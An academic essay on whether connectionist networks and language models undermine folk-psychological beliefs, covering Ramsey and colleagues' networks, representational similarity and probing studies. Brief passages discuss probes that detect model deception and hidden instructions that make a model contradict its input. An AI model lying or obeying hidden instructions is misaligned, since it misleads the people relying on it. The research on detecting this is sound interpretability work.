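The target of the argument is folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want. Ramsey and colleagues treat it as a theory that could be false, and they call three of its claims about beliefs propositional modularity. The first is that beliefs are functionally discrete, so a person can gain, lose or use one without the others. The second is that beliefs are semantically interpretable, which means that each has a content we can state and that psychological generalizations mention this content. For example, people who see a dog nearby typically come to believe that there is a dog nearby. The third is that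 beliefs cause other beliefs and, in the end, behaviour.

Suppose Henry wakes from a nap and has completely forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but nothing else. Most people find nothing odd in this description, which suggests that we think of beliefs as discrete.

Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. When the butler tells him that he spent the evening at the hotel and came back on the morning train, Clouseau concludes that the butler is lying. He may have reasoned from his belief about the hotel, the one about the train, or both. Common sense assumes that there is a fact about which of these beliefs caused his conclusion, even if he has held both for a long time. The same goes for desires. Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant. Either desire could cause her to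 go to the office, but on a particular morning perhaps only one of them did.

Ramsey and colleagues say that having a belief may require many related beliefs. Someone who knew nothing about cars, keys or refrigerators could not come to believe that the car keys are in the refrigerator. They claim only that once someone has the background beliefs, they can gain or lose this one belief while the background stays the same. Similarly, what a bishop can do in chess depends on the other pieces, but a player can take it off the board without moving them.

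So beliefs can have separate vehicles even if holism about their content is true. Davidson's holism easily fits Henry's case because it requires a believer to have many related beliefs, but no particular ones. An extreme holist can also accept separate vehicles, but must reject the usual description of Henry as having lost just one belief. On the extreme view, the vehicles of his other beliefs stay the same, but the contents of all those beliefs change.

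Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, qualifies modularity without relying on extreme holism. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that he unplugged something and that nobody can reach him by phone. Beliefs therefore tend to be lost in small clusters, which is a reason to state modularity more carefully but not to give it up.

### Network A and Network B

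Many older models of memory are propositionally modular. In a semantic network, for example, each stored proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts involved. A programmer can delete the node for "cats have paws" without changing anything else, and can check whether a particular search through memory reached it.

Network A, which Ramsey and colleagues built as a contrast, has sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Every input unit connects to every hidden unit, and every hidden unit connects to the output unit, which makes 68 connection weights. Each hidden unit and the output unit also has a bias, a constant added to its input, so the network has 73 adjustable numbers. A sentence enters the network as sixteen zeros and ones, eight for the animal and eight for the property.

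Training used backpropagation, which repeatedly adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the output error. It stopped when the output was above 0.9 for all ten true sentences and below 0.1 for all six false ones. The table gives the codes and the correct answers. A dash means the sentence was not in the training set.

| Property | Code | Dogs (11000011) | Cats (11001100) | Fish (11110000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
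| fur | 00001111 | true | true | – |
| paws | 00110011 | true | true | – |
| fleas | 00111111 | true | true | false |
| legs | 00111100 | true | – | false |
| scales | 00110000 | false | – | true |
| fins | 00001100 | false | false | true |
| gills | 00000011 | – | false | true |
| eggs (Network B only) | 11001000 | – | – | true |

The trained network also gave the right answers for two sentences that were not in its training data, "Cats have legs" (true) and "Cats have scales" (false).

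No small group of weights holds the information about a single sentence. The eleventh input unit, for example, is on whenever the property is paws, fleas, legs or scales, so changing one of its weights directly affects how the network processes nine of the sixteen sentences. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that no part of the network represents "dogs have fur" in particular, and that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of that proposition played a causal role in a given computation. If Clouseau's memory were like this, the question of which belief he reasoned from would have no answer.

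They then trained Network B on the same sixteen sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Networks A and B differ in many weights throughout, and none of these differences can be identified as the new belief. In a semantic network, by contrast, one could point to the node for the new proposition.

This comparison does not show how much of the difference between Networks A and B comes from the seventeenth sentence. Training normally starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same sixteen sentences would probably also have different weights throughout. To isolate the effect of the seventeenth sentence, one would have to start training Network B from Network A's finished weights, or compare the difference between A and B with the difference between two networks trained on the same sentences.

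The sixteen sentences are also an odd test of separate storage, because a single rule covers them all. The codes for fur, paws, fleas and legs each switch on four or six units, while those for scales, fins and gills each switch on two. A network could get every answer right by responding "true" to dogs and cats when at least four property units are on, and to fish when only two are. The same rule gives the right answers for the cats' legs and scales. Whether or not Network A learned this rule, it did not need to store sixteen separate facts. Henry's belief about his keys is different, since he could not infer from a general rule about keys that he should look in the refrigerator.

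### The conditional conclusion

What Ramsey and colleagues claim to establish is a conditional. Suppose that the right models of human memory are networks with three features:

- They spread each piece of information widely over their weights and biases.
- Their individual hidden units don't stand for anything that we could easily name.
- They are models of cognition itself, and not of how the brain carries out some other kind of cognitive process.

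If so, eliminativism about the propositional attitudes is true, meaning that there are no beliefs or desires. The paper does not argue that human memory is like this, and it notes that anyone who finds eliminativism absurd can use the same conditional to reject the networks as models of human memory.

Even if the three conditions hold, showing that folk psychology is wrong about beliefs is not enough to show that there are no beliefs. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but the planets exist. Phlogiston, which chemists once thought burning things gave off, does not exist, because nothing in later chemistry was similar enough to it. Ramsey and colleagues think that beliefs, like phlogiston, would turn out not to exist if memory were like Network A, but they admit that there is no exact rule for such cases and that their conclusion is a judgement call.

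Some critics doubted that networks like these could store thousands of propositions, or learn a new fact from being told it once. Ramsey and colleagues reply that if the networks fail as models of memory, the antecedent of their conditional is false, which makes the conditional true. This is logically correct, but a conditional that is true only for that reason gives us no reason to doubt that people have beliefs. Language models can now store thousands of propositions, which settles the doubt about size. That doesn't show that human memory works the same way, so the third condition remains open.

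### Could the code be discrete but hidden?

A critic could instead accept the networks as models but deny that they violate propositional modularity. Each proposition may have a discrete code that nobody has found yet. Similarly, a computer running a word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses, and a person reading a list of each address's contents could hardly tell where the sentence is. But someone who knew the system well enough could still erase that sentence and leave the others intact.

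Ramsey and colleagues concede that their networks might contain a covert code of this kind and that its discovery would seriously undermine their argument. They add that critics must show that such a code is likely, since the mere possibility of one would not undermine the argument. This was a fair reply in 1990, but it means that their argument has always depended on what people would find inside trained networks.

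A discrete code for "Fish have eggs" is easy to write by hand. The first two digits of the property code are zero for all the other properties, so the ninth input unit is off for all sixteen original sentences. One can therefore take the finished Network A and change only the four weights from the ninth unit to the hidden units, choosing each weight so that "eggs" has the same total effect on that hidden unit as "scales". "Fish have eggs" then produces the same hidden activations as "Fish have scales", so the output is above 0.9. The answers to the original sixteen sentences do not change, because the new weights have no effect on them. Restoring the old weights removes the new proposition.

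So a network with this architecture can gain or lose one proposition without gaining or losing any others, even though ordinary training on all seventeen sentences need not produce such a network. We can also say definitely that the added code played no part in the response to "Dogs have fur", since the ninth unit was off. A defender of the original argument can reply that these four weights are a small amount of local storage attached to a distributed network, and that the other sixteen propositions are as entangled as before.

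Forster and Saidel make a more general case in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (1994). They take the argument's central idea to be that if several representations share the same nodes and connections, then whenever one is causally active, they all are. They offer a counterexample, which Egan describes as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation. The issue is again whether the parts that behave discretely are really distributed.

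In a second version of the objection, the code is in the hidden units. When the input is "Dogs have fur", the four hidden activations in Network A are (21, 75, 73, 12), apparently as percentages. Each sentence produces its own point in this four-dimensional space, and one could say that the point for "Dogs have fur" is the network's belief that dogs have fur.

Ramsey and colleagues answer that beliefs are standing states. A person keeps many of them for years, whereas Network A has only one activation pattern at a time, and only while it processes a sentence. A language model computes many activation vectors in a single run, but they are just as short-lived, so the reply also applies to probes that read activations. Such a probe detects at most an occurrent judgment, unless there is some reason to link the activation to a standing state.

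One could try to supply the link by identifying the standing belief with a disposition to produce the activation pattern. Network A is always disposed to produce (21, 75, 73, 12) when the input is "Dogs have fur", just as a sugar cube is soluble even when no water is nearby.

Ramsey and colleagues agree that this disposition lasts, but they deny that it is discrete. All the network's dispositions depend on the same weights, so they see no way to say that Clouseau's disposition concerning the train contributed to his conclusion while the one concerning the hotel did not. This is their best reply, because it relies on the feature of common sense that is hardest to give up. But it applies to more theories than they suggest. As Egan points out, even if beliefs are sentences in an inner language, a person can't store a separate sentence for everything they believe, so theories of this kind also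 treat many standing beliefs as dispositions. These theories also need to include an account of how such a belief comes to play a part in a particular inference.

### The output unit is already a probe

Suppose someone trains a truth probe on the four hidden activations of Network A. It is certain that a suitable probe exists, because the network already contains one. If the output unit uses the sigmoid function, as was usual for networks trained by backpropagation, its output is

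output = sigmoid(v·h + c)

where h is the list of four hidden activations, v is the list of four weights leading to the output unit, and c is that unit's bias. This is the same formula as for a logistic-regression probe.

This example uses invented weights, v = (−4, 3, 3, −4) and c = −0.5. For "Dogs have fur", the published activations are h = (0.21, 0.75, 0.73, 0.12), so v·h = −0.84 + 2.25 + 2.19 − 0.48 = 3.12. Adding c gives 2.62, and the sigmoid of 2.62 is about 0.93, so the sentence counts as true. For "Dogs have scales", the invented activations h = (0.70, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60) give v·h = −3.7. Adding c gives −4.2, and the sigmoid of −4.2 is about 0.015, so the sentence counts as false.

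In the real network, the training target guarantees a wide gap. An output above 0.9 requires v·h + c to exceed ln 9, or about 2.2, and an output below 0.1 requires it to be less than −2.2. All ten true sentences therefore lie on one side of a flat boundary in the space of hidden activations, and all six false ones lie on the other. A linear probe that classified all sixteen correctly from these activations would only have recovered the separation that training had produced.

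The probe's success does depend on computation in the hidden layer, since no linear probe could separate true sentences from false ones using the input codes alone. The animal and the property occupy different input units, so a linear classifier on the inputs can only add a score for the animal to a score for the property and compare the total with a threshold. It would have to put the totals for "Dogs have fleas" and "Fish have scales", which are true, above the threshold, and the totals for "Dogs have scales" and "Fish have fleas", which are false, below it. This is impossible because each pair contains the same two animals and the same two properties, so the two totals in each pair add up to the same number.

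None of this shows whether the network stores its propositions separately. Suppose we replaced everything below the hidden layer with a table of sixteen rows, one for each sentence, with each row containing the four activations that Network A would have produced. This table stores each item separately, because we can delete any row without changing the others. A probe on the hidden activations would still receive the same numbers and give the same results, so its accuracy would be the same whether the propositions were in separate rows or spread over 73 weights and biases.

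Network A has a truth direction because its builders trained it to produce one. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes a one-layer network trained to predict the next item in short sequences that pair subjects with attributes. A direction that separates true pairs from false ones emerged even though the network wasn't trained to output truth. The network used this direction to adjust its confidence about the second attribute according to whether the first was true. The direction could emerge even when all the training sequences were true. This network is better evidence than Network A that a truth direction can have a function inside a network. But all the pairs share the direction, so we can't learn from it how the network stores any one of them.

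### Clark and Egan on causes without separate parts

Suppose there really is no covert code. The argument still needs the premise that folk psychology requires one, and several philosophers have rejected it.

In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark points out that people use sentences to describe protein folding, geology and cooking without supposing that proteins, rocks or stews contain sentences. Saying that Pepa believes the sun will shine also describes her with a sentence, and it commits us at most to one or more inner states that support the description. Paul Churchland, who thinks folk psychology is false, himself described networks in which a region of activation space might represent a mouse eating sesame seeds. If a creature had such a region and behaved in ways as complex as ours, Clark sees no reason to deny that something in the creature corresponds to the belief that the mouse is eating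 sesame seeds.

But Clark doubts that we will find such regions. He thinks that when we ascribe a belief to someone, we are commenting on a large body of skills that many specialized networks support together, and that the belief's vehicle may be the whole organism. If this view, which is close to interpretivism, is right, then whether a search for local vehicles succeeds or fails doesn't tell us much about whether someone has beliefs. In *Not The Mind's New Science?*, van Gelder treats connectionist research as evidence in this dispute between philosophers who think beliefs are discrete inner states and those who think they are some function of behaviour.

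Clark also proposed a way to tell which belief caused an action. As Stich reports it in *Do True Believers Exist?*, a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Suppose you see a car crash and dial the emergency number. You wouldn't have dialled without believing there was a crash, but you would have dialled even if you hadn't believed that cats have fur. This test identifies the belief about the crash as the cause without locating either belief in the network.

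Stich replies with the example of Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau reasoned from his belief about the train, and his belief about the hotel played no part. Without the belief about the train, he might well have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. If so, Clark's test implies that the belief about the train was not a cause, even though we supposed that it was. The reply succeeds against this simple test, and the problem is common because people often have several good reasons for one conclusion. To know which reason led to the conclusion, we need to know what process actually took place as well as what would have happened otherwise.

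Egan accepts that beliefs are inner causes but rejects another step in the argument. Ramsey and colleagues infer that, since no discrete part of the network represents a given proposition, the representation of that proposition plays no causal role. This would follow only if a representation had to be a discrete part to be a cause, and they don't argue for that.

Egan adds that causes at one level of description often correspond to nothing in particular at the level below. The general point is sound, but her example is poorly chosen. She says the gene for sickle-cell anaemia has no significance as a biochemical kind, although it certainly causes the disease. Biochemists had known long before 1995 that this gene differs from the normal one by a single letter of DNA. Money is a better example, because a payment is a discrete event with definite effects, yet cash, cheques and bank transfers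 have nothing in particular in common physically.

According to what Egan calls minimalism, folk psychology includes the claim that beliefs are inner states with contents and effects, but no claim about how the brain realizes them. Children of six or seven already explain behaviour by beliefs and desires, and they show no sign of having opinions about cognitive architecture. Folk psychology could still be false of a creature. For example, if Martian scientists moved a robot's limbs and mouth by remote control, the robot might behave exactly like a person, but its behaviour would not come from beliefs of its own.

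Bogdan, in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, presents the same problem as a dilemma. If propositional modularity means only that something in the head implements beliefs, it may well be part of common sense, but Network A doesn't contradict it. Network A does contradict it if it means that the machinery must itself consist of discrete, meaningful units, but there is little evidence that this claim is part of common sense.

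These replies block the inference from distributed storage to eliminativism, but they are less satisfying about Clouseau. Egan shows that the belief about the train could be a cause even if it is spread over the whole network, but does not explain what would make it the cause on an occasion when the belief about the hotel played no part. Perhaps there is often no fact about this in people either. How much that would matter depends on how firmly ordinary people believe there is such a fact. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, came to think that philosophers, himself included, had been wrong to settle such questions without empirical research.

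### Do networks with the same belief have anything in common?

Ramsey and colleagues have another argument, which they credit to Fodor. Networks A and B both store the information that dogs have fur, and one could train any number of others to do the same. In common-sense psychology, people who believe that dogs have fur form a psychological kind that we can make generalizations about. But the networks, they argue, are only a "chaotically disjunctive set", with no common feature that a connectionist could describe and use in a generalization.

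The networks do look chaotic when their weights are compared, but so would networks that were the same in every way that matters. The four hidden units of Network A can be in any of 24 orders without changing the output. One can also reverse a sigmoid unit, so that its activation is high where it used to be low, and compensate by changing the output unit's weight and bias. There are 16 ways to choose which units to reverse, so the network has 24 × 16 = 384 versions with different weights but the same output for every input. A probe trained on one version would usually fail on another.

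The distance between any two activation patterns, such as those for "Dogs have fur" and "Cats have fur", is the same in all 384 versions. This suggests looking for common features in the relations between activations. Churchland had already proposed a theory of content based on such relations, called state-space semantics, in which two concepts are similar if they occupy nearby positions in a network's activation space.

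Fodor and Lepore objected that this theory presupposes the sameness of meaning it was supposed to explain. To say that your concept and mine have similar positions, we first need to know that your space and mine have the same dimensions, and that seems to require knowing what each dimension means.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, compare two networks by presenting the same stimuli to both and recording the hidden activations. They calculate the distance between every pair of activations within each network, then correlate the two lists of distances. The comparison doesn't depend on what the dimensions mean or how many there are. In an invented example, suppose red, yellow and blue produce the points (0, 0), (0.3, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.8) in one network, and (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.5, 0.1) in another. The distances for red–yellow, red–blue and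 yellow–blue are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.5 in the first network, and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 in the second. The correlation is exactly 1, although the networks have different numbers of units and the second network's distances are smaller.

They applied this method to networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple, which gives 196,251 distances per network. To imitate species with different sense organs, they encoded the same light measurements in four ways: as 12 decimal numbers, as 96 binary digits, as overlapping bell curves, and as a three-digit serial number for each sample. Each network had three hidden units. Correlations between networks with the same encoding but different random starting weights were above 0.87. Correlations between networks with different encodings were above 0.8 for the first three encodings and somewhat lower when one network used serial numbers.

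In a second experiment, they varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among the others, the average correlation between networks of different sizes was 0.934 for each of the two encodings. The correlation between hidden activations and inputs was only 0.23 for one encoding and 0.33 for the other, so the networks were not just copying their inputs.

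These results refute the claim that networks trained on the same task have nothing describable in common. They are weaker evidence that different senses lead to the same concepts, because some of the encodings were already similar before training. The decimal and bell-curve encodings were almost perfectly correlated, and the binary encoding had a correlation of about 0.6 with both. Only the serial numbers differed greatly from the other encodings, and in the second experiment the correlation between networks that used them and networks that used the light measurements was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell think shorter training was probably the reason.

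The task also accounts for part of the agreement. All the networks had to sort the samples into the same five categories, so each had to group the reds together and separate them from the blues. If two networks both put samples at distance 0 within a category and distance 1 between categories, their distances have a correlation of 1, even though neither network places purple closer to blue than to yellow. Townsend (2023) has since extended the method to test several theories on which a network represents things through structural relations among its activations.

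Large models are a harder test because different companies train them on different data and for different purposes. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that part of the apparent convergence was an artefact, because similarity scores tend to rise as networks get wider or deeper, even when the networks have no more in common. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores that arise by chance from shuffled data, most of the convergence in overall geometry disappeared. The models still overlapped substantially in which items were close neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*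 (2026) likewise concludes that models share relational structure more than exact distances.

Other researchers have translated between models directly. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) describes work that matches two models' embedding spaces using only their geometry, without any pairs of items known to correspond. This goes further than Laakso and Cottrell, who had to know which stimulus produced each activation. The paper also looks for a similar shared geometry in recordings from different people's brains.

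Two studies tested whether probes transfer between models. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) took probes for truthfulness to a given context from two unrelated models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, and rotated the probe weights of one model to fit the other. This improved transfer, though not to the level found between models of the same family. *Rift* (2026) described each activation only by its similarity to the activations for 48 neutral prompts. A linear probe for deception then transferred between small models from different families. The researchers had told the models to lie, so these lies may be easier to detect than others.

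*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that even within one model, truth probes trained on different tasks can point in nearly unrelated directions, which limits what such a common direction could be. Ramsey and colleagues also asked about a more specific feature, one that the networks storing "dogs have fur" share and the others lack. Neither a shared direction for truth or deception nor a shared layout of colours is such a feature. A direct test would need two groups of networks that differ only in whether they store one chosen fact. It would look for a feature in some of these networks and check whether that feature correctly sorts the rest.

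### What shared geometry does for the instability objection

The measurements help the holist more with the instability objection. Holists who reply that similar contents are enough needed a way to measure similarity without assuming shared contents, and Laakso and Cottrell provide one. They identify activations by the stimuli that caused them, and otherwise use only the distances between activations. They agree with Fodor and Lepore that, in state-space semantics, a representation's meaning depends on its relations to the others, but they deny that this makes it impossible to compare two minds.

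Their method could also measure how much one new belief disturbs the rest. The sixteen sentences that Networks A and B share give 120 pairwise distances in each network, and the correlation between the two lists would show how well the relations among the old sentences were preserved. With the hand-made version of "Fish have eggs", all 120 distances would stay the same. A network can therefore gain a proposition without changing how its earlier representations relate to one another, even if a strict holist insists that a new relation to eggs is a small change in content.

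The distances give some information about what the networks distinguish and group together, which is at best part of content. They don't show which propositions the networks accept, so these numbers are not measurements of shared belief. Activations for "Whales are fish" might have similar neighbours in two networks even if one classifies the sentence as true and the other as false.

Even so, the findings on large models make some versions of holism easier to accept than others. If the content of a representation depended equally on its relations to everything else in the network, different models would rarely share contents, even approximately, because their overall geometries don't agree. If it depends mainly on the representation's nearest neighbours, the models have a good deal in common. A holist who wants two thinkers to be able to share a belief about salmon should therefore say that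 its content depends much more on its relations to beliefs about trout and rivers than to beliefs about the capital of Australia.

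## Decoding studies: reading propositions from activations

Ramsey and colleagues trained the output unit of their 1990 network to separate true sentences from false ones, so it is unsurprising that the unit did so. Most decoding studies use networks trained only to predict the next word of a text or the next move in a game. If a probe finds propositions in their activations, nobody trained the networks to represent them. The probes for single named propositions, such as that the key is in the chest, matter most to holists because they come closest to reading a single content.

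### Beakers and chests

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) tested whether a probe could recover which propositions were true in a simple world from the activations of two language models, BART and T5. They used texts about two such worlds, with a record of which propositions were true after each step. In the Alchemy texts, people pour, mix and drain coloured liquids in a row of beakers. In TextWorld, a text adventure, a player moves through rooms and handles objects such as chests and keys. If a chest contains only a key, it is empty after the sentence "You pick up the key", though the sentence doesn't mention the chest.

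To represent the proposition that the first beaker has two units of green liquid, the method runs the sentence "the first beaker has 2 green" through the model and averages the resulting vectors. It then averages the vectors for the words that introduced the first beaker at the start of the text. In BART and T5, unlike in GPT-2, information can flow from later words to earlier ones, so these vectors can reflect what happened to the beaker afterwards. A linear classifier compares the two averages. In Alchemy, it picks the best-matching proposition for each beaker. In TextWorld, where the player may not have looked everywhere yet, it labels each proposition true, false or unknown.

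The table gives the percentage of cases in which every proposition was right, either about a single beaker or object or about the whole world at that moment.

| Method | Alchemy: single beakers | Alchemy: whole states | TextWorld: single objects | TextWorld: whole states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Probe on a network with random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
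| Guess that nothing has changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Guess the most common final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

The figure for single beakers is less impressive than it looks, because ignoring the story and guessing that each beaker still held its original contents would be right 62.7 per cent of the time. The results for whole states separate the probe from the guesses much more clearly. They also show that a probe can decode most single propositions correctly and still rarely get the whole state right. Alchemy has seven beakers, and if the probe got each one right independently with probability 0.755, it would get all seven right about 14 per cent of the time (0.755 to the power of 7), which is almost exactly the observed figure.

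*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) tested models on their predictions instead of probing them, and got different results from the earlier probing studies. It concluded that the models either did not capture the state of the world or did not use it.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used texts about objects in seven boxes and a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B. It trained 100 yes-or-no probes, one per object. Probes on the final token, where one might expect the model to have combined the information, did not consistently recover the contents of all the boxes. The paper also warns that accuracy scores can overstate how well a probe works. If a text mentions 21 objects and no box holds more than three, a set of probes that always answers "not in this box" is right about at least 18 of them.

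If this is right, large models don't need to combine their information about a situation into one vector. A researcher who probes only the last token may miss propositions that the network stores elsewhere and retrieves when a question requires them.

### What a score has to beat

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks to find out how much of a probe's success is due to the probe itself. A researcher trains the same type of probe on the same activations but replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones, for instance by assigning each word in the vocabulary a random label. Suppose a large probe gets 95 per cent of the real labels right and 90 per cent of the random ones. It is evidently good at memorizing, so its score on the real labels is little evidence about the network. A small linear probe that gets 93 per cent of the real labels right and 60 per cent of the random ones provides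 much better evidence.

In a related check, Li and colleagues kept the labels but trained the probe on the wrong vectors, for instance by decoding whether the chest was open from the vectors for the old key. In Alchemy, probes on the wrong beaker did hardly better than guessing the most common state, so the information about each beaker was in the vectors for that beaker. In TextWorld, on a subset of the data, T5's score for single objects fell only from 94.6 to 93.2 per cent when the probe used the wrong object. An object's state was nearly as easy to read from another object's vectors as from its own. A successful probe on one vector thus doesn't show that the information is only in that vector.

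Control tasks don't reveal whether the text alone gives the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measures this with what he calls a floor, the score of a classifier that receives a simple description of the input and no activations. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. Garg then calculates how much of the distance between them the probe covers:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

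He applied this to several well-known probes, including the one that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on their Othello network. In Othello, placing a disc flips any opposing discs caught in a line between it and another of the player's own, so the colour on a square can change many times. Garg's floor classifier used who had placed each disc but ignored the flips. It got 80 per cent of the squares right, against 46 per cent by chance. A linear probe for black, white or empty got 74 per cent. Since the moves determine the board completely, the ceiling is 1, and U = (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30. On this evidence, the linear probe provided no information beyond a list of who played where. A nonlinear probe did better, with U = 0.45.

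Nanda and colleagues (2023) then replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "theirs", from the point of view of the player about to move. A linear probe for these labels got 99 per cent right, against a floor of 81 per cent, and covered 92 per cent of the distance. The network had been computing the flips, but in terms of "mine" and "theirs" rather than black and white. A single linear classifier can't convert "mine" to "black", because the conversion depends on whose turn it is: "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next.

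Davidson thought we hardly know what it means to ask how the dog thinks of the oak. With the Othello network, we can at least measure a difference between "e4 is black" and "e4 is mine", because a linear probe can read only the second. A probe may therefore fail because the researcher chose the wrong proposition, though the difference doesn't show that the network thinks of the square as its own.

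### How to decode that Greg lives in Italy

A researcher can train a separate probe for every elementary proposition about an Othello board, but a language has too many names, places and relations for that approach. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, therefore decode the parts of a proposition and work out which parts belong together. They used Tulu-2-13b, a 40-layer model based on Meta's Llama 2, and texts that each described two people's countries, jobs and favourite foods.

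Suppose the text is "Greg lives in Italy. Laura lives in Peru." The method has five steps:

1. Run the text through the model and save the vector for every token at layer 20.
2. Apply a name probe to each vector. It contains one direction for each name, obtained by averaging the vectors that go with that name and subtracting the average over all names. It multiplies the vector by each direction and returns the name with the highest product, or nothing if no product exceeds a threshold. Here it returns Greg and Laura, and nothing for words like "lives".
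3. Apply a country probe that works in the same way. It returns Italy and Peru.
4. For each country, calculate how strongly its vector is bound to each name's vector, and choose the name with the higher score.
5. Output LivesIn(Greg, Italy) and LivesIn(Laura, Peru). The relation needs no probe of its own, because in these texts a country can only be the place where someone lives.

The first three steps would give the same result if Greg lived in Peru, so step 4 has to determine which country goes with which name. It works because each vector is roughly the sum of two parts, one for the word and one that marks which pair the word belongs to. In a two-dimensional example with invented numbers, let the pair markers be (1, 0) for Greg, (0, 1) for Laura, (0, 2) for Italy and (2, 0) for Peru. If we multiply the markers for Greg and Italy entry by entry and add the results, we get 0, even though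 they belong together, because names and countries carry their markers in different ways. A matrix H that swaps the two entries corrects for this by turning Italy's marker into (2, 0). The score for Greg and Italy is then 1 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 2, and the score for Laura and Italy is 0.

To find the real H, Feng and colleagues first erased the pairing by moving the markers of both names to the midpoint between them, and doing the same for the countries. When asked which country Greg lived in, the model then gave each of the two countries a probability of one half. Next, they calculated which small changes to a name's vector and a country's vector would together raise the probability of the correct answer. H should match the directions that restore this answer when combined. They therefore derived H from the effects of activations on the model's answers, whereas an ordinary probe is based only on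 correlations between activations and labels.

Feng and colleagues trained the name, country, job and food probes on template sentences, then tested the whole method on short stories and Spanish translations. They measured success by the Jaccard index, the number of correct propositions decoded divided by the number of propositions that are either true or decoded. If a text contains six propositions and the method outputs six, five of them right, the index is 5/7, or about 0.71. The scores were within 10 per cent of those from asking the model directly. When hidden instructions or gender stereotypes led the model to contradict the text, the decoded propositions matched the text more often than the model's answers did.

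Feng's method needs two vectors to read a proposition, which contradicts the second claim of the apparent conflict, that a probe reads the content of a belief from one vector. Neither the vector at "Greg" nor the one at "Italy" represents both the person and the country, so the proposition exists only in the relation between them. *Gradient descent finds parametric manifolds*, a blog post by jackransome, reports that researchers now read the pair markers as numbers for the order in which a text mentions things. If so, a marker has no significance apart from the other markers in the same text. This dependence on relations is modest, because it links a few vectors within one passage and doesn't require the large body of other attitudes that Davidson had in mind.

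The method also doesn't determine the model's attitude toward the proposition. Greg is an invented person, and the model has only read a sentence about him. Chalmers points out that a system can represent a proposition as a belief, a goal or a supposition for the sake of argument, and that these would have very different effects. Feng and colleagues speak of the model's beliefs about a passage, but it is safer to say that they decode the passage's content.

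### Truth probes

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) looked for the attitude instead. They collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Alan Turing invented the power loom". They trained small neural networks as probes on the activations of OPT-6.7B, a Facebook language model. They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed by learning which words go with true statements about a particular topic, such as cities.

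Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on the larger LLaMA 30b and added 10,000 statements about capitals. Probes four layers from the end had accuracies on unseen topics ranging from 73 per cent for animals to 97 per cent for capitals, though the capitals overlap a good deal with the cities in the training data.

Marks and Tegmark did the same kind of work with linear probes in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). One of their methods, which needs hardly any training, subtracts the average activation vector of false statements from that of true statements and uses the difference as the truth direction. Other researchers have added this direction to activations to steer a model's answers.

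Garg's text-only baselines show which of the published probe results matter. For most of the datasets, a classifier given only the words and letters of a statement did no better than chance. But for statements like "fifty-one is larger than forty-two", it reached 97 to 99 per cent, because the wording of the numbers gives the answer away. Probes that do well within such a dataset therefore show very little. Transfer to other datasets is far more informative. When Garg trained the text classifier on the number comparisons and tested it on statements about what Spanish words mean in English, it got 49 per cent right. The published probes got 97 per cent, and it is hard to see how the wording of number comparisons could explain that.

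Transfer also depends on the model and on the logical form of the statements. In a comment on the LessWrong forum post *how well do truth probes generalise*, a co-author of *The Geometry of Truth* reported that truth probes seemed to generalize better in larger versions of Llama 2, which comes in sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained probes on simple statements and tested them on compound ones in Llama-3.1-8B. The probes worked for both "p and q" and "p or q", but worked notably better for "and" on several topics.

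### A truth probe without labels

Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to find a truth direction without telling the probe which statements are true. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. It runs both through the model and trains a probe that outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each. Let p⁺ be the output for the statement and p⁻ the output for its negation. The loss for the pair, which training tries to make small, is

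(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Suppose the probe outputs 0.9 for a statement and 0.2 for its negation. The first term of the loss squares the difference between their sum and 1, which gives 0.1² = 0.01. The second term squares the smaller output, which gives 0.2² = 0.04, so the total loss is 0.05. Without the second term, a probe that always output 0.5 would have zero loss, but the second term raises its loss to 0.25. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 have a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of only 0.0001, so training pushes the probe toward extreme outputs even if the model is uncertain.

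Burns and colleagues' probes were often more than 80 per cent accurate, slightly better than the models' own answers. Accuracy ranged from 84.8 per cent on the best model to 62.1 per cent on GPT-J, the only model built like today's chatbots.

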